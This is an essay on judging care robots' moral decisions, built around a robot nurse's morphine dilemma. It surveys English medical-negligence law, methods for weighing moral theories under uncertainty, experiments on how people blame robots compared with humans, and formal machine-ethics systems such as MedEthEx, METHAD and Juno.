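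Agreement among clinicians is better evidence of the right decision than an average of their choices. For *Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations*, Soff, Benz and colleagues (2025) sent written cases to certified bowel cancer centres in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 123 replied. For one patient whose treatment the guideline left open, 28% of the centres chose a single type of chemotherapy, 39% a combination and 33% none. When the guideline gave a clear recommendation based on good evidence, the centres largely agreed. Clinicians' practice is therefore a reasonable benchmark for settled cases, but averaging their choices in contested cases does not produce a treatment that anyone recommends.

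### The patient's own values

When people disagree, the person who will bear the pain and risk has a strong claim to choose the standard. Clinicians are also poor at guessing what that person would choose. In *Risk taking propensity*, Mackay, Clark and colleagues asked surgeons, nurses and patients about a temporary stoma, an opening in the abdomen that diverts waste while a newly joined bowel heals. Surgeons were more willing to take risks in general, yet they judged the stoma to be in the patient's interest at a significantly lower risk of a leak than patients or nurses did. Mackay and colleagues suspect that surgeons feel personally responsible when a join leaks.

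Sometimes the patient's wishes are unknown or contradictory. The Marine with the broken thigh may be unconscious. A cancer patient who asked last week to stay alert for visitors may beg tonight for anything that stops the pain, and it isn't obvious which request should count. In *Machine Medical Ethics*, Johan Hoorn asks whether a robot caring for a patient with advanced dementia should obey every command. The patient's wishes also can't settle a case in which following them would leave someone else worse off. The Marine can consent to traction, but not on behalf of the people waiting for medication at the field hospital.

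### Moral theories and fair procedures

A moral theory would make the robot's decisions consistent and might cover situations nobody foresaw. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, while deontologists hold that some duties bind us even when breaking them would do more good. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues illustrate this disagreement with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Equipment at a television station has fallen on a man, who is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Waiting an hour would not make his injury worse, but he would be in agony throughout. If viewers' small disappointments simply add up, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there, but Scanlon thought no audience was large enough.

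Hooker and Kim propose a deontological test. Under this test, a programmer may build a rule into a machine only if it is rational to believe that the reasons for the rule would still hold if everyone with those reasons followed it. Their example is an ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to a meeting. If all ambulance drivers did that, the city would crack down and the siren would no longer serve that purpose.

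The test seems to rule out a robot nurse that gives extra morphine whenever a patient asks and nobody is watching, because hospitals would soon lock up the drug if robots followed this rule. A narrower rule might pass, such as giving a small dose when the pain is severe, the doctor is unreachable and approval is very likely. Hooker and Kim require the most general honest statement of the programmer's reasons, to stop people from making bad rules pass by adding details. Two honest programmers could still disagree about which details are part of the reason.

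Choosing one theory is also risky. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) cites Bogosian's argument that when opinion is widely divided among theories, any single one is unlikely to give the right decision. Fisher and colleagues add that a manufacturer who builds in one moral code may impose one culture's morality on another. But rival theories often recommend the same act, and then an assessor who needs only the verdict doesn't have to choose between them. In *Machine Medical Ethics*, for example, Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas constructed a utilitarian alternative to the Andersons' method, and it gave the same verdict on the medical case the Andersons had studied.

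People who reject each other's theories may still agree on a way to decide. A hospital could ask a panel of nurses, doctors, patients and relatives to debate the morphine limit and vote on it. Those who lost the vote would have been heard, and the panel could change its mind later. But a fair procedure can produce a bad answer, and two equally fair procedures can produce different answers. The certified cancer centres, for example, all have boards with specialists from at least six fields, but they split three ways over the same patient.

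### How English law handles contested practice

English courts have long dealt with disputes between doctors without deciding who is right. John Bolam entered a London psychiatric hospital in 1954 after more than a decade of depression, according to *A responsible body of medical men* (2021) by the medical defence organisation MDDUS. He suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which can cause violent muscle contractions. His doctor had used neither restraints nor a relaxant drug. Doctors disagreed about these precautions, and MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus* notes a common belief that restraints could sometimes make fractures more likely.

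Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors reject it. The test comes from a judge's instructions to a jury, which found for the hospital. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, the House of Lords later applied it to a disputed decision to operate. A surgeon's decision to operate can be reasonable at the time even if the operation turns out to have been unnecessary.

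The limit on this rule comes from the case of Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old who had two frightening episodes of breathlessness in hospital. The doctor responsible did not come. During a third episode his heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage and later died. The hospital accepted that the doctor should have come, but she said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The family therefore had to show that leaving the tube out would have been negligent. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) reports that five experts said any competent doctor would have used the tube, and three said it would have been inappropriate. The trial judge had doubts about the three but felt unable to substitute his own view for theirs, so the family lost.

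The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1997, partly because inserting the tube would have required anaesthetising a small child, which carried its own risks. It added that a court may reject an expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all", though it expected this to be very rare. In *Hucks v Cole*, for example, a doctor knew that a patient's infected skin carried bacteria that could poison the blood, and did not give penicillin. Several distinguished doctors said they would have done the same, but the court found the doctor negligent because the danger was grave, penicillin was cheap and easy to give, and the experts' reasons were unsound.

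The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) confirms both the Bolam test and the Bolitho limit. It also explains that doctors judge which treatments are reasonable, but the patient decides which risks to take. The court had established the patient's right to decide in the earlier *Montgomery* case, about a doctor who did not tell a pregnant woman with diabetes that a vaginal birth carried a 9% to 10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck. The doctor expected her to ask for a caesarean if she knew.

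To show how the two rules fit together, the court imagined a case with ten possible treatments. The doctor, supported by a responsible body of opinion, considers only four of them reasonable. The doctor must discuss those four with the patient but need not mention the other six. A hospital could divide the morphine decision in the same way. Clinicians would set the range of doses that a responsible body of clinicians accepts, and the robot would follow the patient's wishes within that range.

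The Bolam test has always had critics. *The Bolam Test Lives On* argues that the judge in *Bolitho* would not have been replacing medical opinion with a layman's had he followed his own view, since five experts already agreed with him. Courts decide between experts in every other field, and Australian courts do not let professional practice alone settle the matter. A writer on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog similarly criticizes judges who treat doctors' codes as the definitive statement of what patients are owed.

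The Bolam test decides whether a doctor was negligent, and a decision can be free of negligence without being the best one available. This also calls for caution with robots, because a doctor who follows a respectable minority view affects their own patients, while a manufacturer that builds the same view into 10,000 robots could make it normal practice without persuading most of the profession.

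### Three possible verdicts on a robot

An assessor can still borrow the basic idea by classing a robot's action as wrong on every serious view, permissible on every serious view, or contested, meaning that serious views differ. A view is serious if informed people hold it, apply it consistently to similar cases, and can defend it under the kind of scrutiny the experts failed in *Hucks v Cole*. They need not be a majority. Unlike the "responsible body" in the Bolam test, they also need not be doctors, because the choice between pain and risk isn't purely medical.

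| Action | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The robot nurse gives a begging patient a dose that will probably stop their breathing | Wrong on every serious view |
| The robot nurse gives a patient less relief because of their race | Wrong on every serious view |
| The robot medic applies traction to a Marine who consents, and the delay harms nobody | Permissible on every serious view |
| The robot nurse gives a modest extra dose that the doctor would very likely have approved | Contested |
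| The robot nurse makes the patient wait an hour for the doctor | Contested |

The dangerous dose belongs in this table even though some people defend assisted dying. In *Machine Medical Ethics*, Ryan Tonkens argues that robots may help eligible patients to die at their sound request, but he wants strict rules that human specialists help to set. Even on his view, a robot would be acting wrongly if it gave a lethal dose at night to someone who asked for pain relief.

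In the morphine case, giving the dose and waiting are both contested, so the robot has no option that is acceptable on every serious view. The shoulder surgeons mostly disagreed about whether the operation works, so their dispute does not belong in the contested category.

The weak point is deciding whose moral views count as serious. If the assessor is too generous, a single philosopher with a clever argument can make almost any action contested. If the manufacturer picks the views, it may leave out those by which its robot would be judged wrong. Hospitals could publish the list of views they considered and invite people to suggest others, though someone would still have to reject some suggestions.

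### Weighing moral views with numbers

Calling a case contested does not tell the robot what to do. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is right rather than about the facts, have proposed a way to choose. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord develop it at length in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Each moral view gives every action a score, called its choiceworthiness. Each view also has a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how much confidence it deserves, and the credences add up to 1. The decision-maker then picks the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

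total for an action = sum over all views of (credence in the view × the action's score on that view)

Here is the calculation for the morphine case with three views and invented numbers.

| Action | Respect for wishes (0.5) | Avoiding harm (0.3) | Obeying authority (0.2) | Total | Total with authority scores tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 10 | −4 | −6 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Wait for the doctor | −8 | 2 | 6 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
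| Reduced dose | 5 | 1 | −4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The full dose, for instance, gets 0.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.6, the highest score. But moving just six percentage points of credence from respecting wishes to avoiding harm would tie the full and reduced doses at 1.76 each, and hardly anyone could claim to know their confidence in a moral view that precisely.

It is also unclear where the credences should come from. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) treats them as the proportion of people who endorse each theory. That makes the method a kind of weighted vote, and surveys could supply the weights, but a view's popularity is different from the probability that it is true.

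Szabo and Modgil also want credences to change with the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may need. The insulin matters most if the blockade continues, and the robot is bad at predicting whether it will. Szabo and Modgil therefore cut the weight of the utilitarian verdict on that one action to a tenth.

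When the weights given to moral theories differ between actions, the method can choose an action that every theory ranks below another. Suppose one theory scores action A at 10 and action B at 9, and a second scores A at 2 and B at 1. If the theories' weights are 0.1 and 0.9 for A but 0.5 each for B, then A totals 2.8 and B totals 5, so the method picks B even though both theories prefer A. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and not necessarily as a flaw. A simpler fix would be to leave the credences alone, since a utilitarian who doubts that the blockade will last should already value the insulin less.

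### Comparing one view's points with another's

The last column of the morphine table shows a deeper problem. Tripling the authority scores changes the overall winner from the full dose to the reduced dose, even though it changes nothing for someone who believes only in obeying authority. That person still prefers waiting to the reduced dose and the reduced dose to the full one, and the gaps keep the same proportions. The full dose wins if the multiplier is below 2.5, the reduced dose between 2.5 and 3.1, and waiting above 3.1. The hospital cannot work out the correct multiplier from the idea of obeying authority. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* describes what is missing as an exchange rate between the theories' units.

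The same problem lets an unlikely view determine what the robot does. Suppose the hospital adds a fourth view with a credence of only 1%, on which any unapproved dose scores −1,000 and waiting scores 0. With the other credences scaled down slightly, the totals become about −7.4 for the full dose, −8.0 for the reduced dose and −2.2 for waiting. The robot waits because of a view that the hospital considers 99% likely to be false. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo et al., 2023) examines which ways of combining theories avoid it.

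One response is to follow the view with the highest credence instead of combining views. Respect for wishes has the highest credence, at 0.5, so the robot gives the full dose. But suppose someone divides that view into two versions, one about what patients want now and one about what they wanted when they were calm, with a credence of 0.25 each. Avoiding harm then has the highest credence, at 0.3, so the robot waits, even if both versions favour the full dose.

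In *Intertheoretic value comparison*, Tarsney (2018) defends combining moral views, at least for theories that share principles. He argues that there are often good grounds for comparing these theories exactly, and that we should not abandon the approach because other theories resist comparison. In the morphine case, someone who cares about the patient's wishes and someone who cares about harm might agree on how bad an hour of severe, unwanted pain is, and the hospital could use that hour as a shared unit. This would not help with the view that the robot should obey authority, which may give the patient's pain no weight.

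Variance voting does not require a shared unit. It rescales the scores so that every view's scores have the same average and spread, then weights them by credence. Each view's influence therefore depends on its credence, not on the size of its numbers. In the morphine case, the reduced dose wins with 0.23, compared with −0.09 for the full dose and −0.13 for waiting. Tripling the authority scores does not change these results.

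Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result of variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman showed this in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. When they added a "doomsday" option that would harm a great many people, variance voting often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, although it never picked doomsday.

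The same thing can happen to the robot nurse if its options include a lethal overdose that scores −10 for wishes, −50 for harm and −10 for authority. The overdose correctly ranks last, but the full dose now beats the reduced dose by 0.67 to 0.51. The −50 widens the range of harm scores so much that rescaling nearly eliminates the difference in harm between a full and a reduced dose. A patient could therefore get more morphine because an engineer included an absurd option in the software's list. Ecoffet and Lehman also tested Nash voting, in which each theory has a limited voting budget to use strategically, and the doomsday option did not affect the result in their example.

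The hospital could instead use only each view's ranking of the actions, giving two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. When these points are weighted by credence, all three actions tie at one point. The earlier choice between them therefore depended entirely on the scores, which nobody knows how to compare.

Assessors learn most from the calculation by repeating it with many different credences and scales. An action that never scores highest under any reasonable set of numbers is a poor choice, and the hospital can reject it without settling exactly how the scales compare. In the morphine case, this test rules out none of the three actions, because each scores highest under some plausible set. A manufacturer that reports only the highest total omits the choice of scale that produced it.

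## What the public accepts from a robot, and what that proves

The methods for weighing moral views score an action the same way whoever performs it, but many people seem to care who does. In a series of experiments, people who read about an act by a robot rated it differently from people who read about the same act by a human. This difference could mean that robots have duties of their own, in which case an assessor could not simply apply the rules for nurses and surgeons. It could also mean that people distrust robots, or that the stories left out details that readers filled in for themselves.

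### One miner or four

Malle, who described the morphine case, and Scheutz, who led the naval project, have used a trolley problem set in a coal mine to study what people accept from a robot. A train without brakes is about to hit a wall and kill four miners. A repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. Participants learn what the repairman or robot did, say whether it was morally wrong, and assign blame from 0 to 100.

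In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle report an early experiment in which the human received an average of 60 points of blame for diverting the train and 12 for doing nothing, while the robot received 40 and 29. Both got more blame for acting than for doing nothing, but the difference was much smaller for the robot. This differs from the usual summary, which is that people blame humans more for acting and robots more for failing to act.

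Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), then tested whether the result depends on what people picture. They ran three online experiments, with 633, 941 and 423 participants, and illustrated the story with drawings of a human, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI. The first and third experiments produced these average blame scores:

| Experiment | Who decided | Blame for acting | Blame for doing nothing |
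|---|---|---|---|
| First, neutral wording | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First, neutral wording | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, no picture | Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| Third, no picture | Robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with picture | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, with picture | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

The second experiment was the largest, and it did not replicate the first. Participants blamed both the human and the mechanical robot more for acting, by 18.1 and 13.4 points. The evidence from the third experiment is also weaker than reported. The paper gives a p-value of 0.031 for the comparison without pictures, but that matches the reported test statistic only if the test is one-sided. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.06, and the p-value for the comparison with pictures is 0.08. Only the first experiment therefore meets the conventional 5% threshold.

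Malle and Scheutz conclude that people hold only mechanical-looking robots to a different standard and judge humanoid ones much like humans. This may be true, but when they compared the two robots directly in the first experiment, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Participants also judged the stationary AI much like the human, although it looked the least human of all. Malle and Scheutz say they can't readily explain this.

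Small changes in wording matter too. In the first experiment, the asymmetry vanished when the text described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of switching it onto the side rail. Scheutz and Malle gave 199 people a version in which hitting the lone miner slows the train, so his death is the means of saving the others. Of these participants, 36% thought it was wrong to divert the train and 16% thought it was wrong to do nothing, with no difference between robot and human. This version also puts more emphasis on saving lives, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

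Another problem with trolley cases is that following the rule against killing always means doing nothing. A participant who objects to the robot's inaction may not care about the rule, and may just see no use for a robot that does nothing. In *Innocence over utilitarianism* (2023), Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues avoided this problem by having a lifeguard choose between saving two drunken motorboaters and saving the fisherman they crashed into. Across eight experiments with 3,752 people, participants generally thought better of a robot that saved the innocent fisherman. The preference reversed when all three were equally innocent or equally at fault. This suggests that people consider fault as well as numbers when they judge a robot's choice.

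### Forcing medicine on a patient

Research on nursing robots comes closer to the morphine case. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports an anthropologist's interviews with 30 residents of nine Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. They heard a story about a robot nurse that forces medicine on an unwilling patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear, but many were so worried about losing control over their lives that they forgot the nurse was a robot. They disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some found a human more unnerving, because a human would knowingly violate the patient's wishes. Others said they could at least ask a human for reasons.

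Laakasuo and colleagues then ran four experiments. They report 2,150 participants, but the main analyses cover 1,883. In the story, a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to make sure a patient takes medicine, but the nurse has information that the patient does not absolutely need it. The nurse either forces the patient to take it or respects the patient's refusal. Participants rated the decision on ten statements, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

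In the first experiment, a robot nurse that used force scored 0.97 points lower than a human nurse who did the same. In the second, the gap was 0.58 points for competent nurses and 0.68 for incompetent ones. In the third, it was 0.56 if the patient survived the next day and 0.70 if the patient died of an unrelated illness. The gap also appeared in the fourth experiment, whether a human doctor or an AI gave the order. When the nurse respected the patient's refusal, the robot usually scored about as well as the human.

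This result is much more consistent than the one from the coal mine, but its meaning is less clear. A nurse who respects the patient in this story also disobeys the doctor, so participants may have wanted a robot that respects refusals, or one that questions bad orders.

Other researchers adapted the story for 524 adults, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, and found no such gap. In their version, the nurse explains why the medicine matters, then either accepts the refusal or tells the patient that she will have to take it, without using force. Moral acceptance averaged 5.16 out of 7 when the nurse accepted the refusal and 4.54 when the nurse insisted, and whether the nurse was a human or a robot made no detectable difference. But participants held the human more responsible than the robot (4.44 versus 3.30). Perhaps people object specifically to a robot's use of physical force, though the two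 studies also differed in their samples and in other details of the story.

The same participants rated the insistent nurse as slightly more trustworthy than the one who gave way (5.37 against 5.11), even though they found insisting less morally acceptable. A hospital that chose by trust ratings alone would have picked the behaviour that people found less acceptable.

### Ending life support

The largest set of experiments is about euthanasia. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues ran eight experiments with 5,837 people in total, reported in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025). In the basic story, a man has been in a coma for five years and will probably never wake. A human or robot doctor either turns off his ventilator or keeps it on. Among 628 English speakers, approval of turning it off was 0.76 points higher on a 7-point scale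 when a human rather than a robot decided. Among 301 Czech speakers, the gap was 0.52 points. Neither group showed a detectable difference when the doctor kept the ventilator on.

In Finnish and English samples, approval was highest when one human recommended turning off a patient's ventilator and another decided. It was lower when an AI made the recommendation, even if a human reviewed it and made the final decision.

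Another experiment, with 830 people, is the most relevant to the morphine case. A terminally ill patient who is conscious and struggling to breathe repeatedly asks a human or robot doctor to end the suffering. The doctor withholds a respirator, removes one, relieves the patient's pain in a way that also causes death, or deliberately gives fatal sedation. Participants approved of the robot significantly less than the human in three of the four cases, including the fatal sedation and the pain relief that caused death. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the human–robot difference disappeared for active euthanasia, including lethal injection.

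Removing the respirator was the only exception, with a gap of 0.29 points (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.70). That interval includes both zero and 0.43, the average gap across all four cases, so the result is weak evidence that a patient's request makes people judge robots and humans alike. Laakasuo and colleagues call the whole set of studies exploratory because none of their hypotheses held up consistently.

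### Distrust and missing details

Doubts about a robot's competence fit people's ratings better than general distrust of robots does. General distrust would lower approval whatever the robot did, so it doesn't easily explain why people rated a robot as highly as a human for respecting a refusal or for keeping a ventilator on. If a robot has misjudged a coma patient's chances, turning off the ventilator is an irreversible mistake, while keeping it on leaves time for someone to notice the error.

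Laakasuo and colleagues tested this by telling 1,089 people how well the doctor in the coma story had been performing. When both doctors were highly competent, the gap for turning off the ventilator shrank to a non-significant 0.15 points. But a gap of 0.47 points appeared for keeping it on, which is strange if people only wanted a robot whose competence they doubted to choose the safer option. In the forced-medication study, describing the robot as competent did not remove the gap. Doubts about competence probably explain part of the gap, but they do not explain all of it.

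Explanations seem to make only a small difference. In another experiment, 1,097 people read about an AI that turned off life support using either an easily explained algorithm or an opaque one. The explainable version scored 0.21 points higher, about the same gain as from an extra 12 percentage points of accuracy. The experiment included no human doctor for comparison, so it can't show whether explanations would narrow the gap between robots and people.

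The stories also leave out details about the robot's abilities. A human nurse who holds down a frightened patient can feel them struggle, stop if they choke, and call the doctor. Readers do not learn whether the robot can do any of this, so two readers with the same moral principles could rate it differently because they pictured different machines. A better experiment would specify that the robot can do all these things and makes no more mistakes than the nurse. If readers still rated the robot and the nurse differently, that would be better evidence that people apply different moral rules to robots.

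Blame scores are also hard to interpret because between 23% and 36% of participants in the three illustrated coal-mine experiments said that an artificial agent was not a proper target of blame, and many of them expressed this by setting the scale to zero. Those zeros lower the robot's average but are not evidence of what it should have done. When Malle and Scheutz asked whether the decision was wrong, which is closer to the assessor's question, they found no reliable asymmetry in any of the three experiments.

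### Whether a robot can have different duties

Someone can think that a robot should never have been making a decision and still think it decided correctly. In the nursing-robot paper, Laakasuo and colleagues compare this to a child who has to make a decision that no child should face. We would object to the situation, but we could still ask whether the child chose well. We can ask the same about a robot nurse that gives the modest extra dose of morphine.

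Still, a person's role can change what they ought to do. A doctor, for example, may authorise a dose that a nurse may not. Forced treatment may likewise be tolerable only if whoever carries it out can listen to the patient, reconsider, and answer for the decision afterwards. One 73-year-old care-home resident pointed out that a human nurse could at least ask the doctor what the order meant. If a robot can't do these things, a rule that sometimes permits nurses to force medicine on patients may not apply to it.

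The case against different duties for robots and nurses compares them in otherwise identical situations. Suppose either one would give a patient the same drug despite the same refusal. The robot is as gentle as the nurse, understands the objection equally well and can stop just as quickly, and a doctor will answer for the decision either way. Anyone who thinks the act is right for the nurse and wrong for the robot has to name a morally relevant difference, and being a machine doesn't seem to be one.

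A double standard also doesn't show which of the two judgements is mistaken. The Finnish participants read about a patient who refused medicine that was not absolutely necessary. They may have judged the robot correctly and been too lenient with the human.

These arguments are more compatible than they seem, since both allow different rules for robots and humans when there is a relevant difference between them. Accountability is a plausible difference, but a hospital could supply much of it by keeping a nurse on call who can hear the patient's objection and stop the robot. If that made forced treatment acceptable, the problem was a lack of accountability, and a human nurse who answered to nobody would lack it too. Appearance is a poor reason for different rules, because a humanoid body does not change whether a robot should divert a train. If people's verdicts depend on the body, some of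 them are wrong.

### What an assessor can use

A robot's action is acceptable if people would approve of it or at least put up with it, and correct if it meets the right moral standard. The experiments measure acceptability, which matters in practice because a robot can't relieve the pain of a patient who refuses its care. A hospital should expect more anger if a robot forces treatment on someone than if a nurse does. It should also expect some people to object to an AI's advice about life support even when a doctor makes the decision.

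These predictions are rough because most participants were healthy adults rating a short story, and they may react differently as patients or relatives. The results also support different predictions for the morphine case. People might approve of a robot that gives the extra dose, because it puts the patient's request above the doctor's authority. But if the patient then dies, the risky-pain-relief result suggests that people would judge the robot more harshly than a human.

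The public's reaction to the case of the Marine with the broken thigh is no easier to predict. The forced-medication results suggest that if he screamed at a robot medic to stop and it carried on, people would think worse of it than of a human who did the same. But the patient in those stories could manage without the medicine, while the Marine might bleed to death. The coal-mine results, though limited, hint that people may also blame a robot for doing nothing.

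Approval ratings alone cannot show that a robot's decision is morally correct. A survey average can show that many people hold a view, but not that they apply it consistently or could defend it. Consistency is doubtful in at least one case. When Scheutz and Malle asked about the human repairman first, 14% of participants called his inaction wrong. Among participants who had just judged a robot's inaction, 35% called the repairman's inaction wrong, although the miners' situation was the same. A robot that gave Black patients less pain relief would be acting wrongly even if most people approved.

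Participants' reasons are more useful to an assessor than their scores. Some care-home residents, for example, wanted someone to explain the order, so a hospital can check whether a patient who objects at night can reach a person with the authority to stop the robot.

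## Writing the standard so that a machine can be checked against it

A hospital may decide that its robot nurse should follow the patient's wishes within a range of doses that clinicians accept. Testers can't check the robot against that rule yet, because it leaves open which wish counts if the patient changes their mind, and whether a robot that waits for the doctor has broken the rule. The standard has to be precise enough that two people checking the same action would get the same answer.

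Researchers have tried many times to write a moral standard that a machine can be checked against. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 machines with some form of ethical theory in their programming. The four approaches below each start from something different: ethicists' verdicts, numerical descriptions of clinical cases, models of cause and effect, and sentences in plain English. Each approach leaves some of the moral choices where the people approving the standard may not look.

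### Learning a rule from ethicists' verdicts

A prima facie duty holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. A nurse has such a duty to relieve pain and another to avoid endangering the patient's breathing. A list of duties doesn't show which one should take priority when they conflict, so the Andersons used software to work that out from ethicists' verdicts on individual cases.

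Anderson, Anderson and Armen tested the idea in a system called MedEthEx. It dealt with one kind of dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a carer must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties were avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The dilemma had 18 possible combinations of these duties, and the software used verdicts on four of them to produce a principle that covered the rest.

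Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The software then subtracts one action's scores from the other's. In the following two simplified cases, which use invented scores, a patient refuses a drug that would probably save their life.

| Reason for refusing | Avoiding harm (try again minus accept) | Doing good | Autonomy | Ethicist's verdict |
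|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear of medicines | +4 | +4 | −2 | Try again |
| Firm, well-informed religious belief | +4 | +4 | −4 | Accept |

The software looks for a rule that fits every verdict, using a technique called inductive logic programming. It starts with a rule so general that any action is preferable to any other. This would recommend accepting the frightened patient's refusal as well as challenging it, so the software adds a condition: the preferable action must do better on avoiding harm by at least 1. The new rule gets the frightened patient right but would have the carer pester the religious one. The software therefore adds that the preferable action may not do worse on autonomy by more than 2. Now nothing in the rule recommends accepting the religious patient's refusal, so the software adds an alternative. The finished rule prefers one action to another when:

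(difference in avoiding harm ≥ 1 and difference in autonomy ≥ −2) or (difference in autonomy ≥ 3)

The principle that MedEthEx learned has the same form. Under it, a carer should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting the refusal would do any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit.

This kind of rule is easy to check because anybody can work out from the scores what the robot should have done. But the verdicts don't fully determine the rule. In the simplified example, a harm threshold of 4 would fit both cases as well as a threshold of 1, and no ethicist chose between them. If the harm difference for another frightened patient were only 2, a threshold of 1 would require the carer to try again, while a threshold of 4 would give no answer.

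The scores matter even more, because they can settle the moral dispute before the rule is applied. Suppose the robot nurse applies the finished rule to the modest extra dose of morphine. The dose carries some risk to breathing, so it scores −1 on avoiding harm. The patient is in agony and may not be thinking clearly, so giving the dose scores only +1 on autonomy, and waiting scores −1. If untreated pain counts as a serious harm, waiting scores −2 on avoiding harm, and the rule favours the dose. If it counts only as a missed benefit, waiting scores 0 on avoiding harm, and the same rule favours waiting.

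The Andersons' later system, GenEth, makes some of these decisions visible. An ethicist builds the list of duties and features in a dialogue with the software. If the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the software flags the contradiction. The ethicist must then add a feature that separates the cases, use a finer scale or change one verdict. In a test of the principles GenEth produced, ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or 88%.

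That is good evidence that a few verdicts can generalise to new cases, but it's less useful for contested ones. When ethicists disagree, somebody has to leave out one of their verdicts, and the finished rule will then apply to the contested case like any other, with no indication that ethicists disagreed about it.

### A network tuned on clinical cases

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) also started from prima facie principles in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, but they trained a network instead of inducing a rule. Their system, METHAD, advises on whether to start, continue or withdraw a treatment. It uses the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed for medicine in 1979: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and justice. According to the METHAD project page, these principles apply across many types of case and are fairly easy to translate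 into numbers.

A user enters the patient's condition and preferences as numbers. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, the output is a number from 0 (against the treatment) to 1 (in favour of it).

Between the two is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of quantities joined by positive or negative weights. The software repeatedly recalculates each quantity from the ones that feed into it, typically like this:

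new value = f(sum of weight × current value, over all incoming links)

The function f maps the result into a fixed range. In *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022) set the weights with a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of weights, keeps those whose answers come closest to the ethicists', then combines and randomly alters them to produce the next batch.

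Changing one weight can reverse the result, as a single step with invented numbers shows. Suppose a map rates the extra morphine at 0.9 for relief, 0.4 for danger and 1 for the patient's request, with weights of 2, −4 and 1. The sum is 1.8 − 1.6 + 1 = 1.2, which a common choice of f, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts to 0.77, in favour of the extra morphine. If the weight on danger were −8, the sum would be −0.4 and the output 0.40, slightly against. An assessor can look these weights up, and Hein and colleagues consider their model highly interpretable, but knowing that the weight on danger is −4 doesn't show whether it should be.

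Hein and colleagues report that METHAD approximates their ethicists' answers "fairly well", but the choice of cases limits what this result can show. IEAI's *METHAD* (2024) explains that the project used realistic hospital situations with a "common understanding about the permissible resolutions". Such settled cases are sensible material for training and testing, but they make an output near 0.5 hard to interpret. The case could be contested, or it could be settled but unlike anything in the training set.

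Large language models can now answer the same questions in ordinary prose. In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier (2026) compares METHAD with ChatGPT and finds that they differ considerably in how easily people can interpret them and in the mistakes they make. He thinks an ideal adviser would combine the two.

METHAD's inputs describe the patient but not the carer's reasons for acting. A nurse who gives morphine to relieve pain and one who gives the same dose to hasten death would enter the same numbers. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, compare METHAD with a model that also rates the agent, including the agent's intentions. Intentions matter even more in the principle of double effect, under which a harm may be permissible as a side effect of a good act but not as the means to it.

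### Double effect as five conditions

Software can apply this principle if someone first describes the situation as a set of causes and effects. HERA, a library for building morally competent robots, works this way. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) explains that HERA represents each situation as a model and each moral principle as a logical formula, then checks whether the formula holds in the model.

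Juno is a later version of HERA. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, set out how it applies double effect. A person lists the possible actions, the background facts, the consequences and the mechanisms that connect them. They also give each item a positive, negative or zero value and record which consequences each action is meant to bring about. An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

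1. The action itself has a value of at least zero.
2. Every intended consequence has a value of at least zero.
3. At least one intended consequence has a value above zero.
4. No bad consequence is a cause of a good one.
5. The values of all the consequences that occur add up to more than zero.

The fourth condition needs a definition of cause. One thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To test this, the software switches the first thing off in the model, leaves everything else alone and recalculates.

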